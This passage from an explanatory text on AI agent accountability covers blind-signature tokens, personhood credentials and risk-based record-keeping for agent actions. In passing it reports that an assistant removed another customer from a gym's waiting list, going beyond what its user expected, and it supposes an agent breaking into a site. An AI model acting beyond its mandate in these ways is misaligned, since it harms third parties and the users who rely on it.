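2. The issuer signs it by calculating 7⁷, which leaves 28. It never receives the 5.
3. The device divides 28 by the disguise to get 14, which is the issuer's signature on 5.
4. The agent shows the site 5 and 14. The site calculates 14³, which leaves 5, so the signature is valid. The site stores the 5 so that nobody can use it again.

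Real systems use numbers with hundreds of digits and hash the serial number first. Even if the issuer and the site compare records, they can't tell from the numbers which user received the token. But the time of the request might identify the user if only one person asked for a token that minute.

The token proves that the issuer accepted somebody, but that person may have sold it or had it stolen. It also doesn't show what the person allowed the agent to do. The issuer is still a gatekeeper because it decides what counts as proof of being a real person, and if it accepts only passports, it excludes people who don't have one.

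Anonymity also makes it harder to trace harm. If an agent with such a token breaks into a site, investigators can't use the token to find the agent's owner. *Personhood Credentials* (2024), by Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues, proposes a partial remedy in which each person gets one credential that produces a different, permanent pseudonym for each site. A site can permanently ban an abuser without learning their name, and other sites can't link the same person's pseudonyms. That would be enough for a discussion forum, but a bank that may have to recover 4,800 euros needs to know who its customer is.

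### Matching the burden to the stakes

The EDPB insists that data protection principles are not negotiable, but accepts that companies may apply them differently depending on the risk. A firm could also adjust its record-keeping to the risk.

| Action | What to record | Protection and access | How long to keep it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a meeting to a calendar | The agent, the time and the previous entry, so that the user can undo the change | The user's own account; no outside copy | A few weeks |
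| Paying 4,800 euros | The order, the source of the account number, the signed approval and the bank's reply | A hash chain, with the latest hash held by an auditor; the invoice encrypted separately | As long as bookkeeping law and possible claims require |
| Recommending that a patient stop a medicine | The model version, the patient data it used, its advice, and the doctor's decision and reasons | The medical file, with a log of everyone who reads it; only salted hashes outside the clinic | As long as medical records law requires |

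The type of action is only a rough guide to the safeguards it needs. A calendar entry that reads "oncology, Tuesday, 10:00" reveals as much as some medical files, so it needs strict limits on access even though the action is trivial. An agent can also do more than the user expected, as the assistant did when it removed another customer from a gym's waiting list. A thousand payments of five euros can cost a firm more than a single payment of 4,800 euros.

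A firm could set the minimum record based on what the agent can do, and have the software keep more when something unusual happens, such as a payment to a new account or a blocked request. An agent that can only read and write one calendar would need very little logging. If the firm later gave the agent access to email, it would have to review that minimum.
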